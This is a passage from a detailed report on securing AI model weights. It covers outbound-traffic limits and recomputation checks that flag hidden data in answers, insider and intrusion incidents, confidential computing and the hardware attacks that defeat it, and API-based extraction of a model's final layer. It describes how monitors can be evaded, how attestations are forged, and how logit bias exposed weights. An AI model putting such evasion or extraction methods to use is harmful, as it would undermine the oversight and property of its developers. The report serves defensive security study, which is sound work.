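| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days, 0.2% chance of success | 188 days, 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days, 89% | 4 days, over 99% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days, over 99% | 4 hours, over 99% |

According to the study's summary, compression cuts the time needed for a theft from months to days, which matches the service that also sends images. For a service that sends only text, compression cuts the time from 16 years to six months. It makes the most difference there because a theft that was hopeless becomes likely to succeed. A service that sends images and speech produces enough outbound traffic for a thief to succeed without compression.

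The results depend heavily on the chance of detection. If it were 1% a day instead of 0.1%, the thief's chance of success with compressed weights and a text-only service would fall from 83% to about 15%. The researchers chose the lower figure because they assumed a careful thief would keep activity low. They acknowledge that their model doesn't make detection more likely as the thief sends more data.

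Text takes up much less data than images. As a simple precaution, a provider can therefore generate images and speech on separate machines, so that only text has to leave the servers that hold the language model's weights. It can also compress the text before it leaves, as Greenblatt proposed in 2024, which allows a lower limit on outbound traffic without delaying answers.

### Making stolen weights less useful

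Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights themselves. In one, they trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger, far too little to offset a 14-fold reduction.

Another defence rearranges the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers showed that a thief could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer. Rebuilding a whole model was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down.

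They were most optimistic about watermarks, faint patterns in the weights that record when and where a particular copy was in use. Adding one took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it in full after further training on 1.2 million tokens. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but if the stolen model turns up later, it can help the owner prove where it came from and find the server that leaked it.

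However, the test was mild. The researchers did not deliberately try to remove the watermark, and their own method for repairing compressed weights used about 800 times as much training as the watermark test did. Compression also alters the weights before that training starts, so a thief who compressed and repaired the weights this way might erase the watermark unintentionally.

### Checking answers by recomputing them

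If a thief has to hide stolen data inside normal-looking answers, the provider can search those answers for it. Simple filters catch crude attempts, such as long strings of numbers or text to which a language model assigns very low probability, but a careful thief can produce text that passes both tests.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a stronger check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). When the server draws each token from the model's probabilities, it derives the draw from a starting number called a seed. Someone who knows the prompt, the model and the seed can therefore repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer. A thief who hides data in the answer has to choose some tokens that the calculation would not have produced.

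The provider would record every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, well-protected server would take a random sample of these records and recompute each token, and the security team would investigate large differences. Checking takes less computation than generating the answer did, because the server already has the full answer and can process all its tokens at once instead of generating them one by one.

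The provider can check a small sample of messages. Suppose a service sends out one terabyte of text a day as 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each, and a thief has tampered with 1% of them. A random check of 100,000 messages, or 0.02% of the total, would include about 1,000 of the altered ones. The choice of messages must be unpredictable, because a thief who knew which ones would be checked could send the data in the others.

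Recomputed answers don't always match the originals. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together, and the rounding can change which of two tokens the model picks. In the researchers' tests, the token changed at about 2% of positions. The check has to tolerate such differences, and a thief can exploit that tolerance.

Rinberg and colleagues model weight theft as a game to work out how much a thief could gain. An attacker who controls the inference server receives a random string of n bits, representing the weights, and tries to send it to an accomplice inside an answer. A "warden" passes or flags the answer. The attacker wins if the warden passes it and the accomplice recovers the whole string. The warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest answers with probability at most α and no attacker beats blind guessing by more than ε.

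In this game, if the warden would accept k different tokens at some position, the attacker can convey at most log₂ k bits by choosing among them. That is zero bits when only one token is acceptable and one bit when two are. Without any check, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow almost 17 bits per position. Adding up these limits across an answer gives the most data an attacker could hide in it by any method.

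Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an undetected thief could use less than 0.5% of the capacity that would otherwise be available, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The result is an upper limit on how much a thief could send without being flagged. It doesn't measure how often or how quickly the provider would catch someone who sent more.

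The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If the provider checked every token from a server producing 10,000 a second, a 1% rate would mean 100 false alarms a second, and a 0.01% rate would mean one. The researchers leave each provider to decide how to combine suspicious tokens into an alert about a user or a machine.

Compressing the weights would cancel part of the gain. In the example with 1,000 servers, a 200-fold slowdown would lengthen the theft from 7 hours to 58 days, but compressing the weights 16 times would shorten it to under 4 days. These figures are again for the thief's best case, in which they control every answer. A security team that responds quickly may have time to stop a theft that takes four days, but one that takes 7 hours could finish overnight.

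The method also depends on demanding assumptions. The thief must have no other way to get the weights out, such as a laptop or the timing of messages. The logs and the checking server must stay secure even though the thief has broken into the inference servers, so a provider may need to run them on separate hardware and software. An attacker who writes the prompts might find some that produce more uncertain positions than ordinary conversations do. The provider also has to keep prompts and answers at least until it has checked them, which conflicts with any promise to customers not to store them.

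Providers may have a reason to build such a system even if they doubt anyone will attack them this way, because the same comparison reveals faults in the software that runs the model. Customers otherwise notice these faults only as worse answers.

### Reports from inside OpenAI

In autumn 2026, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express reported that some OpenAI employees had been warning its leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

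In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, with help from one of Anthropic's models. Hacktron said the researchers reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. They reported their findings to OpenAI, which said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

OpenAI told Reuters that the repository does not contain its models' weights, and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict access controls. If so, OpenAI has followed one of RAND's basic recommendations, to restrict weights to a few closely monitored places. No outsider has publicly confirmed this, and the reporting doesn't mention whether OpenAI limits outbound traffic. There is no report that the intruders got near the weights, but this is only mildly reassuring, because national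 security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

The break-in supports Anthropic's decision to plan for intruders who are already inside. It also shows that egress limits can't protect code and research notes, which are so small compared with weights that a thief could copy years of them without exceeding even a strict limit. In 2023 an outsider took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI, which said the hacker had reached only internal chat channels open to the whole company. RAND left such information out of its study partly because it is much harder to protect than weights. More people need it for their work, and an engineer can memorize some of it.

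Insiders are a problem for the same reason. On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a former OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room and using an internal AI tool to look up which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He has been charged but not convicted. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for China. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights would not have prevented either case.

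In late October the security start-up Cathedral Systems said that it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached chat channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data included business contacts and basic account records. As with OpenAI, nobody has reported a theft of weights.

RAND's experts argued most about measures that would slow a company's work, and former OpenAI staff describe the same conflict between security and speed. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and now regularly reviews its internal tools. According to one person familiar with the matter, it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure.

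## Running weights on machines that others own: confidential computing

Limits on outbound traffic work best when the developer controls the building, the network and the staff around the weights, but often it controls none of them. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how developers rent chips from cloud companies to meet demand for inference. The developer runs its own software on the rented machines, but the cloud company owns the servers, the links between chips and the network switches, and other tenants may share some of this hardware.

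During training, the weights change constantly and stay in a few closely managed clusters. The developer then copies the finished weights to many data centres, where they remain in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. Because these copies don't change, a thief can steal the weights in pieces over months and reassemble them.

Some customers buy a model through the cloud company they already use. For example, when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic's weights run on Amazon's machines. Other customers want the model in their own building because the law or their own rules stop them from sending data to a cloud. Google sells its Gemini models to such customers on Google Distributed Cloud, servers that customers keep on their premises and can run with no outside connection.

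Google says these servers support confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data and code in use from the machine's owner. The servers use Intel's version for the main processors and NVIDIA's for the GPUs. Cohere and the French company Mistral also install models on customers' machines. Both publish the weights of many of their models, so they have less to lose from theft than Google does.

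### How a developer releases encrypted weights

A machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. On an ordinary rented server, the cloud company can then copy them through the hypervisor, the software that splits a physical machine into virtual ones. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory under a key that the hypervisor can't obtain. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Intel's older system, SGX, protects individual programs.

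The developer needs proof that a distant server is really using this protection before it sends anything secret. Attestation, a signed hardware report of what software a machine is running, supplies the proof. A typical release of weights goes like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and uploads the encrypted file to the cloud. It keeps the decryption key in a key service, a program on a machine that it trusts.
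2. The server starts a protected virtual machine. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads, called a measurement. Changing even one byte of the software would change the measurement.
3. The virtual machine generates a fresh pair of encryption keys and requests an attestation report. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the new public key and a random number from the key service, which stops anyone from reusing an old report.
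4. The key service checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates and compares the measurement with the value that the developer approved. The GPU supplies its own signed report, which the key service also checks.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key so that only that virtual machine can read it, and sends it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and loads them onto the GPU.

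If the cloud company changes the software so that it copies the weights to a disk, the measurement changes and the key service does not send the key. But the measurement only identifies the software, so a server running the approved version will pass the check even if that version has a flaw that lets an intruder read its memory. The developer therefore has to examine the software before approving it and withdraw approval when someone finds a flaw.

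If the model is installed on a customer's premises with no outside connection, the key service has to be there too, and the developer can't withdraw approval remotely.

### What NVIDIA's version covers and what it costs

Large models run mostly on GPUs, so protecting the main processor isn't enough. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. According to Jain and colleagues, it encrypts data moving between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same protected group. It also blocks the hypervisor and the cloud company from reading the GPU's memory.

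The weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory because the GPU reads them for every token it generates, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. An attacker who probed this memory directly could read the weights. Probing it is harder than tapping an ordinary server's memory, because the GPU's memory is sealed in the same package as its processor, while ordinary memory modules plug into slots.

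Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements that put the slowdown from confidential computing at about 10% to 20%, and say that most inference runs without it as a result. Other tests have found smaller slowdowns. In 2024, researchers including staff of Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, measured a slowdown below 7% for most typical requests on NVIDIA's H100, and close to zero for large models and long prompts. The GPU calculates at almost its normal speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way in and out. A large model spends more of its time calculating, so the delay is a smaller share of the total.

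Even a small slowdown is expensive for a large provider. If a company with 100,000 GPUs lost 10% of their output, it would need about 11,000 more to make up the difference.

Every machine that handles the weights also has to support the protection. Jain and colleagues point out that a single unprotected server, or a different make of chip, breaks the protection. Google has announced its first confidential computing system for TPUs, the AI chips it designs. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the system, the TPU 8tx, pairs Google's chips with AMD processors. AMD's SEV checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. Google claims almost no loss of speed but has not published key security details, and its documentation still says that customers can't attach TPUs to its confidential virtual machines.

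### When the customer checks the provider

In the release procedure above, the developer checks a machine before trusting it with weights. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses attestation to let customers check Apple's servers. When an AI request is too demanding for an iPhone's own chip, the phone can send it to these servers, which Apple built for this purpose. The phone first compares the servers' attestations with a public log of approved software. It then encrypts the request so that only servers running software from the log can read it.

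Apple publishes the software so outside researchers can look for code that stores or leaks prompts, and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Apple says the servers delete each request after answering it, and that its own staff cannot log in and read requests. The user must still trust Apple's chips and the keys Apple puts in them.

Apple owns both the model and the servers, so it doesn't need to hide the weights from the machine's owner. It designed the system to hide prompts from itself. A developer that rents servers from Amazon mainly wants to hide its weights from Amazon. Confidential computing can do that, and it will also hide the law firm's contract from Amazon. But the developer chose the software inside the protected machine, and that software may store every prompt and send the developer a copy. The key service will approve the software because it is what the developer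 intended to run.

| Arrangement | Who checks the machine | Weights hidden from its owner | Prompts hidden from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sends its key to an attested cloud server | Developer | Yes | No |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | User's phone | No | Yes |
| Customer runs an open-weight model on an attested cloud server | Customer | Not needed | Yes |
| Developer and customer each check the same cloud server | Both | Yes | Yes |

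The last arrangement is the hardest to build. The customer, or someone the customer trusts, has to inspect the software to be sure that it doesn't leak prompts, but the developer may regard that software as a trade secret. Because the developer can't read prompts, its staff can't review them for misuse. The developer can run automatic filters inside the protected machine, but it has less information to work with when a filter makes a mistake.

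The customer's check can also fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an ordinary encrypted connection. In a diversion attack, the customer's software verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data to a different, compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, a system for handling WhatsApp users' AI requests. Attestation can show what software a machine is running without showing where the machine is, so the customer may be talking to the wrong one.

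### Attacks on protected memory

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways around confidential computing.

Three of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. KU Leuven in Belgium announced one of them, called Battering RAM, in 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack on DDR5, the newer memory that current servers use. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to both observe and alter what a processor reads from DDR5 memory.

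Three more attacks need only software, and all target AMD. Tom's Hardware covered the first to appear, Fabricked. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes BadFuse, and *Mior* (2026) describes an attack of the same name.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers read or forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Read and changed memory protected by Intel's SGX |
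| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Took the key behind an Intel machine's attestations, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host's software | None | Read and changed AMD virtual machines' memory; forged attestations |
| BadFuse (May 2026) | Software only | None | Took the root secret behind attestation on AMD's Milan chips |
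| Mior (September 2026) | Control of the host's software | None | Read and changed AMD virtual machines' memory; forged attestations |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | $159 in parts | Read an Intel virtual machine's memory; forged attestations |

TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in how servers encrypt memory. Whenever the processor writes the same data to the same address, the encrypted result is the same. An attacker who can see the encrypted data still can't read it, but can tell when a value appears again. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this, but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte.

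Chuang and colleagues used these repetitions to recover a signing key. When Intel's software signs a report, it repeatedly reads entries from a small table, and a few bits of a secret number determine each entry it reads. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry, then watched which ones the software read. This gave them the secret number a few bits at a time, and they could calculate the key from it. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for tapping memory at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

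With the key, they could sign a report stating that any machine was running any software under full protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and ran the web interface for a language model with no protection while passing NVIDIA's check. If a developer relies on attestation to release its weights, an attacker could trick the key service into sending the decryption key to an unprotected machine, then copy the weights there without tapping a GPU's memory.

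The TEE.fail interposer only observes traffic, while DDRop's makes the memory discard data that the processor is trying to write. It introduces an error into the write command, then blocks the signal the memory module would use to report it. The old data stays in memory. It still decrypts normally when the processor reads it, because the encryption doesn't show whether data is current.

The researchers used this to take over Intel's page tables, the records of which memory each virtual machine may use. Intel's firmware clears the space for a new table by writing empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so entries that the attacker prepared earlier stay in place and give the attacker's virtual machine access to any address in memory. The researchers then tried to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which had a 50% chance of working on each attempt. After succeeding, they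 copied the machine's memory unencrypted and restored the original settings so that the victim would notice nothing.

They also changed the measurement of their own virtual machine to match a trusted one, and Intel's firmware signed the forged measurement. Intel offers a stronger memory setting that prevents the debug attack, but De Meulemeester and colleagues say it doesn't prevent the forgery. An attacker who wants model weights might need only the forgery. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down. DDRop runs at full speed, which makes it harder to notice.

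The software-only attacks don't require anyone to visit the data centre. Fabricked and Mior both interfere with the Infinity Fabric, the part of an AMD processor that routes traffic to memory. Mior redirects the reads and writes of AMD's security processor to a device that the attacker controls. The security processor then finishes its start-up checks without detecting that it has failed to set up the table recording who owns each page of memory. The hypervisor can then read and change memory that the table should have protected.

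### Where the machine is kept

Intel and AMD don't promise protection against the interposers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Both companies said the same about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which adds that the effect on AMD's chips was more limited. The exclusion doesn't cover Fabricked or Mior, because AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect virtual machines from a malicious hypervisor.

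AMD sometimes fixes attacks outside its stated scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces firmware updates that fix another attack requiring physical access. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change its memory encryption with an update. Servers already in use are therefore likely to remain vulnerable to interposers until their owners replace them.

The vendors' position is defensible for a well-guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against these attacks, points out that an attacker has to install an interposer directly on the machine, which is harder in a guarded building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might still be able to install one, including technicians with access to the racks and anyone who handles the equipment during delivery. A government could also compel a cloud company to give it access.

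Weights are much less secure on a customer's premises, because the customer has the keys to the server room and can open the machine at any time. Google's on-site Gemini servers use Intel's TDX, which both TEE.fail and DDRop defeated. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen weights this way, and Google may have added locks, tamper alarms or contractual penalties. But a developer that puts valuable weights on a customer's premises can't rely on the processor alone to protect them from that customer.

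Chuang and colleagues describe two precautions that some operators have begun to adopt. The first is to verify that a server is in a secure cloud facility before trusting its attestation. The second, which is stricter, is to approve individual processors known to be in secure places. If a developer's key service accepted only those processors, an attacker could not obtain the weights with a signing key taken from a second-hand server. Neither precaution protects against an attacker who works in the approved building.

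### Scrambling the layout of weights in memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues at Georgia Tech presented in June 2026, is a software defence that doesn't need special hardware. It is meant to protect developers who rent GPUs from three kinds of attacker: one who controls another computer on the same network, one who controls a GPU that shares the high-speed links between chips, and one who has physical access to the server and taps its wiring.

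Such attackers see only raw bytes, without the serving software's record of where each part of the model is. They can still work out the structure, because PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, place weights in large continuous blocks and read them in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network exactly from traffic on the connection between the main processor and the GPU. Another, TunnelS, copied GPU memory during idle moments on that connection without interrupting the model's work.

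CloakLM limits how much useful data an attacker can collect from the connection to the GPU. It also shuffles the layers and the weights within them, and scatters the blocks of GPU memory that hold them. The serving software keeps a map so it can still find everything. Jain and colleagues tested the system on Llama and Qwen models and report that it ran at close to normal speed. That would make it faster than confidential computing if the 10% to 20% slowdown they cite for the latter is typical, though the advantage is small if lower estimates of that slowdown are right.

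The protection is also much weaker. CloakLM assumes that the operating system, hypervisor and firmware are trustworthy. A cloud company that wanted the weights could use its control of the hypervisor to look for the map. Even without the map, an attacker with a full copy of the weights could try to put them back in order, because they are unencrypted. Like the rearrangement that Brown and colleagues tested, shuffling would probably slow a thief down but would not guarantee that the weights stay secret.

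Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They intend CloakLM to work alongside confidential computing, and the two fit together reasonably well because NVIDIA leaves weights unencrypted in GPU memory, and CloakLM makes a stolen copy of that memory harder to use.

### Do Anthropic's promises cover its partners' staff?

In late 2025 a critic accused Anthropic of breaking its own security policy by running Claude in other companies' data centres. The policy at the time promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The critic argued that these had to include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude to their customers and compete with Anthropic in AI.

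Claude was available in so many of these companies' cloud regions that its weights were probably in a large number of ordinary data centres. A senior executive at one of the companies could order a team to take them. With that backing, the team could change the access logs, direct a new copy of the model to a machine it had prepared, and work on the hardware undisturbed. The critic believed a competent team would succeed and concluded that Anthropic could not honestly claim to be protected against such a theft.

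The critic thought the theft was unlikely, and estimated a 6% chance or so that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Others thought even 6% was far too high, since executives would risk prison and the company would lose much more than it could gain. This is a good reason not to worry much about the scenario, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the policy, which promised protection against espionage teams without assuming they would fear getting caught.

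Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to cloud partners without exception. He also pointed to a May 2025 change that excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people who can get access to systems that process the weights, from the threats the standard covers. Another Anthropic employee likewise said at first that the critic's scenario was out of scope.

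The critic objected that "insiders" normally means a company's own employees. If the term also covered everyone at a cloud company who could get to the servers, the exclusion might apply to thousands of people instead of 50 to 100. The second employee replied that he had understood it to mean people with authorised access to the weights. On that reading, a partner's technicians who could touch the machines without that authorisation would still be in scope. He believed Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

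This reply conceded much of the critic's point about wording, but they still disagreed about whether a partner's staff could get the weights out. One defender of the cloud companies cited Amazon's Nitro System, server hardware that gives Amazon's staff no administrator account for reading customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated its protections, and that Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs recommends safeguards that most data centres don't yet have.

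The Nitro review is good evidence that an Amazon employee can't copy the weights just by logging in. It is weaker evidence that Nitro would stop a team that can open the server and has an executive's help in changing its software. TEE.fail and DDRop show what attackers with both advantages can do against Intel's protection, but the researchers didn't test either attack on Nitro. The critic was right that the policy promised more than Anthropic had publicly shown it could deliver, but the critic hadn't shown that such a theft would work.

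If the February 2026 version of the policy covers insider threats, as reported, Anthropic can no longer exclude its partners' staff by calling them insiders.

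## Recovering parameters through the API: the 2024 extraction of a final layer

Egress limits and confidential computing protect weights from people who can reach the machines that hold them. A customer with an API key can't reach those machines, but the provider calculates every answer from the weights, so the answers can reveal information about them. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the customer is meant to read the answers.

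Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested whether a customer could work out a model's weights from its answers. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI gave them permission to try the attack on its models. For under $20, they recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, except for a transformation that can't be determined from the answers.

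The attack relied on two features that OpenAI and Google offered at the time. One returned log-probabilities, or logprobs, which show the probability the model assigned to each of its top few choices for the next token. The other, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the chance of particular tokens, for example to stop a model from using a certain word.

### How the scores reveal the final layer

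To choose each token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, written h. The final layer then turns h into a score for each of the V tokens in the model's vocabulary:

z = Wh

Here W is the layer's table of weights, with V rows and d columns, and z is the list of V scores, also called logits. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The model's width, d, is much smaller than V. For example, the largest LLaMA model that Carlini and colleagues tested has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192.

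Every list of scores is a mixture of the same d columns of W. If a customer puts the scores for many prompts side by side in a table, the table's rank is at most d, where rank is the largest number of columns that are independent, meaning none is a mixture of the others. Once the customer has d independent columns, every further prompt gives a column that is a mixture of those.

Take a model with five tokens and a width of two. The customer sees only the three columns of scores:

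| Token | Row of W (secret) | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Token C's score for prompt 1 is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. Each token's score for prompt 3 is the sum of its scores for prompts 1 and 2. Any other prompt's scores would also be a mixture of the first two columns, though the proportions might differ.

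A real model's table is too large for the attacker to spot this pattern by eye, so the attacker calculates the table's singular values, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction. For this table they are 17.4, 3.5 and 0, and because two are above zero, the width is two. In a real model, rounding errors make the last values tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the point where the values suddenly drop.

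The customer can also use the first two columns of scores as a substitute for W. The substitute's rows are (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (5, 5), which are the true rows multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, G. The substitute preserves relationships between tokens. For example, row C is the sum of rows A and B in both W and the substitute.

More queries won't reveal G, so the scores alone can't identify W exactly. A model with the substitute as its final layer, and with h adjusted to match, would give identical scores. Carlini and colleagues proved that this ambiguity also exists in real transformers, the type of model behind nearly all current chatbots.

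### Getting scores that the API doesn't show

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the top five tokens, so the attacker needed a way to see the others. A logprob is the token's score minus a constant that depends on all the scores, so the attacker also needed a way to remove that constant.

Logit bias solved both problems. The attacker adds a large bias B to token i, which pushes it into the top five, and compares its logprob y with that of a reference token R. The constant is the same for both and cancels out:

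zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

For prompt 1 above, the attacker takes E as the reference and adds a bias of 10 to D. D's score rises from 0 to 10 while E's stays at 5, so the API reports a logprob for D that is 5 higher than E's. Subtracting the bias from that difference shows that D's real score is 5 lower than E's.

One query can do this for four tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the width needs far fewer, because scores for slightly more than d tokens are enough.

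### What the attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open-weight models, where they could check the result. For five of the models, the recovered width was within one of the true width. The smallest GPT-2 model has a nominal width of 768, but the attack gave 757. The researchers found that the model used only 757 dimensions at its normal numerical precision.

They then attacked five models that OpenAI was selling in January 2024:

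| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. To protect the other models' weights, the researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage. They chose the G that best fit the extracted layer to the true weights, which a real attacker could not do without having those weights. The typical error was then below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in the open models. The researchers deleted the extracted data afterwards.

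Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, at the University of Southern California, found the same weakness independently. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, at an estimated cost of under $1,000. The singular values of these lists dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would make the measured width too large.

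Finlayson and colleagues then guessed, on the basis of another guess, that the model used about 7 billion weights for each token, like most known models of that width. They noted that its total number of weights could be much higher if it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token.

### How much of a model this is

The final layer contains V × d weights, and its share of the total shrinks as models grow. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) lists the dimensions needed to calculate that share. In Pythia-70m, a tiny research model, the layer has 50,304 × 512 weights, or about 26 million, more than a third of the model. In Llama 3 70B, it has 128,256 × 8,192 weights, or about 1.05 billion, which is 1.5% of the model. Brown and colleagues assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights in their study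 of theft. In a model of that size, a final layer twice as wide as Llama's with the same vocabulary would hold about 0.1% of the weights.

A thief can't run this fraction alone, because using W requires h, and calculating h requires all the earlier layers. The width gives a competitor a rough idea of a model's size, and the layer might help with other attacks. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer. They wanted to show that extracting exact parameters from a commercial model was possible, since earlier methods worked only on small, simple networks.

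The attack stops at the final layer because only that layer's output is simply its input multiplied by a matrix. Earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, which don't preserve sums. For example, a step might replace negative numbers with zero. The inputs (3, −2) and (−3, 2) add up to (0, 0), which the step leaves unchanged, but their outputs, (3, 0) and (0, 2), add up to (3, 2). The rank argument depends on outputs combining in the same way as inputs, so an attacker can't rely on it for earlier layers.

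The earlier layers also differ from W in shape. The final layer expands d numbers into a much longer list, which leaves a pattern that the attacker can detect. Most earlier layers take in and output d numbers, so even a purely linear one would not leave the same pattern. According to the researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the attack is unlikely to extend directly to the whole model.

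### How OpenAI and Google responded

The researchers had known of the method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December and gave them 90 days. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted the use of logit bias together with logprobs. Anthropic's API was not vulnerable because it had never offered logit bias.

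A user in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that logit bias still influenced which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs that the API returned. An attacker could therefore no longer use the bias to bring an unlikely token into the reported list. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another user noted that the API could now return 20 logprobs instead of five.

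The change made the attack more expensive but still possible. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model just begins to choose it, and the bias needed equals the gap between that token's score and the top token's. The best version of this approach takes 3.7 queries per score, up from a quarter of a query, and Carlini and colleagues put the overall increase in cost at about tenfold. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a similar search as still possible on OpenAI's API more than a year later. That search was used to recover hidden prompts, such as the instructions a company puts before its users' messages.

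Providers could have done more. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack while preserving one common use of logit bias. They also showed how to disguise a model's width by adding dimensions filled with random noise, which made GPT-2 appear 1,024 wide instead of 768. Limiting queries per customer is less promising because an attacker can use many accounts.

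### Extraction research since 2024

Later work has uncovered more detail about hosted models but has not recovered much more of their weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, still cites the 2024 attack under exact extraction, which it separates from imitating a model's behaviour.

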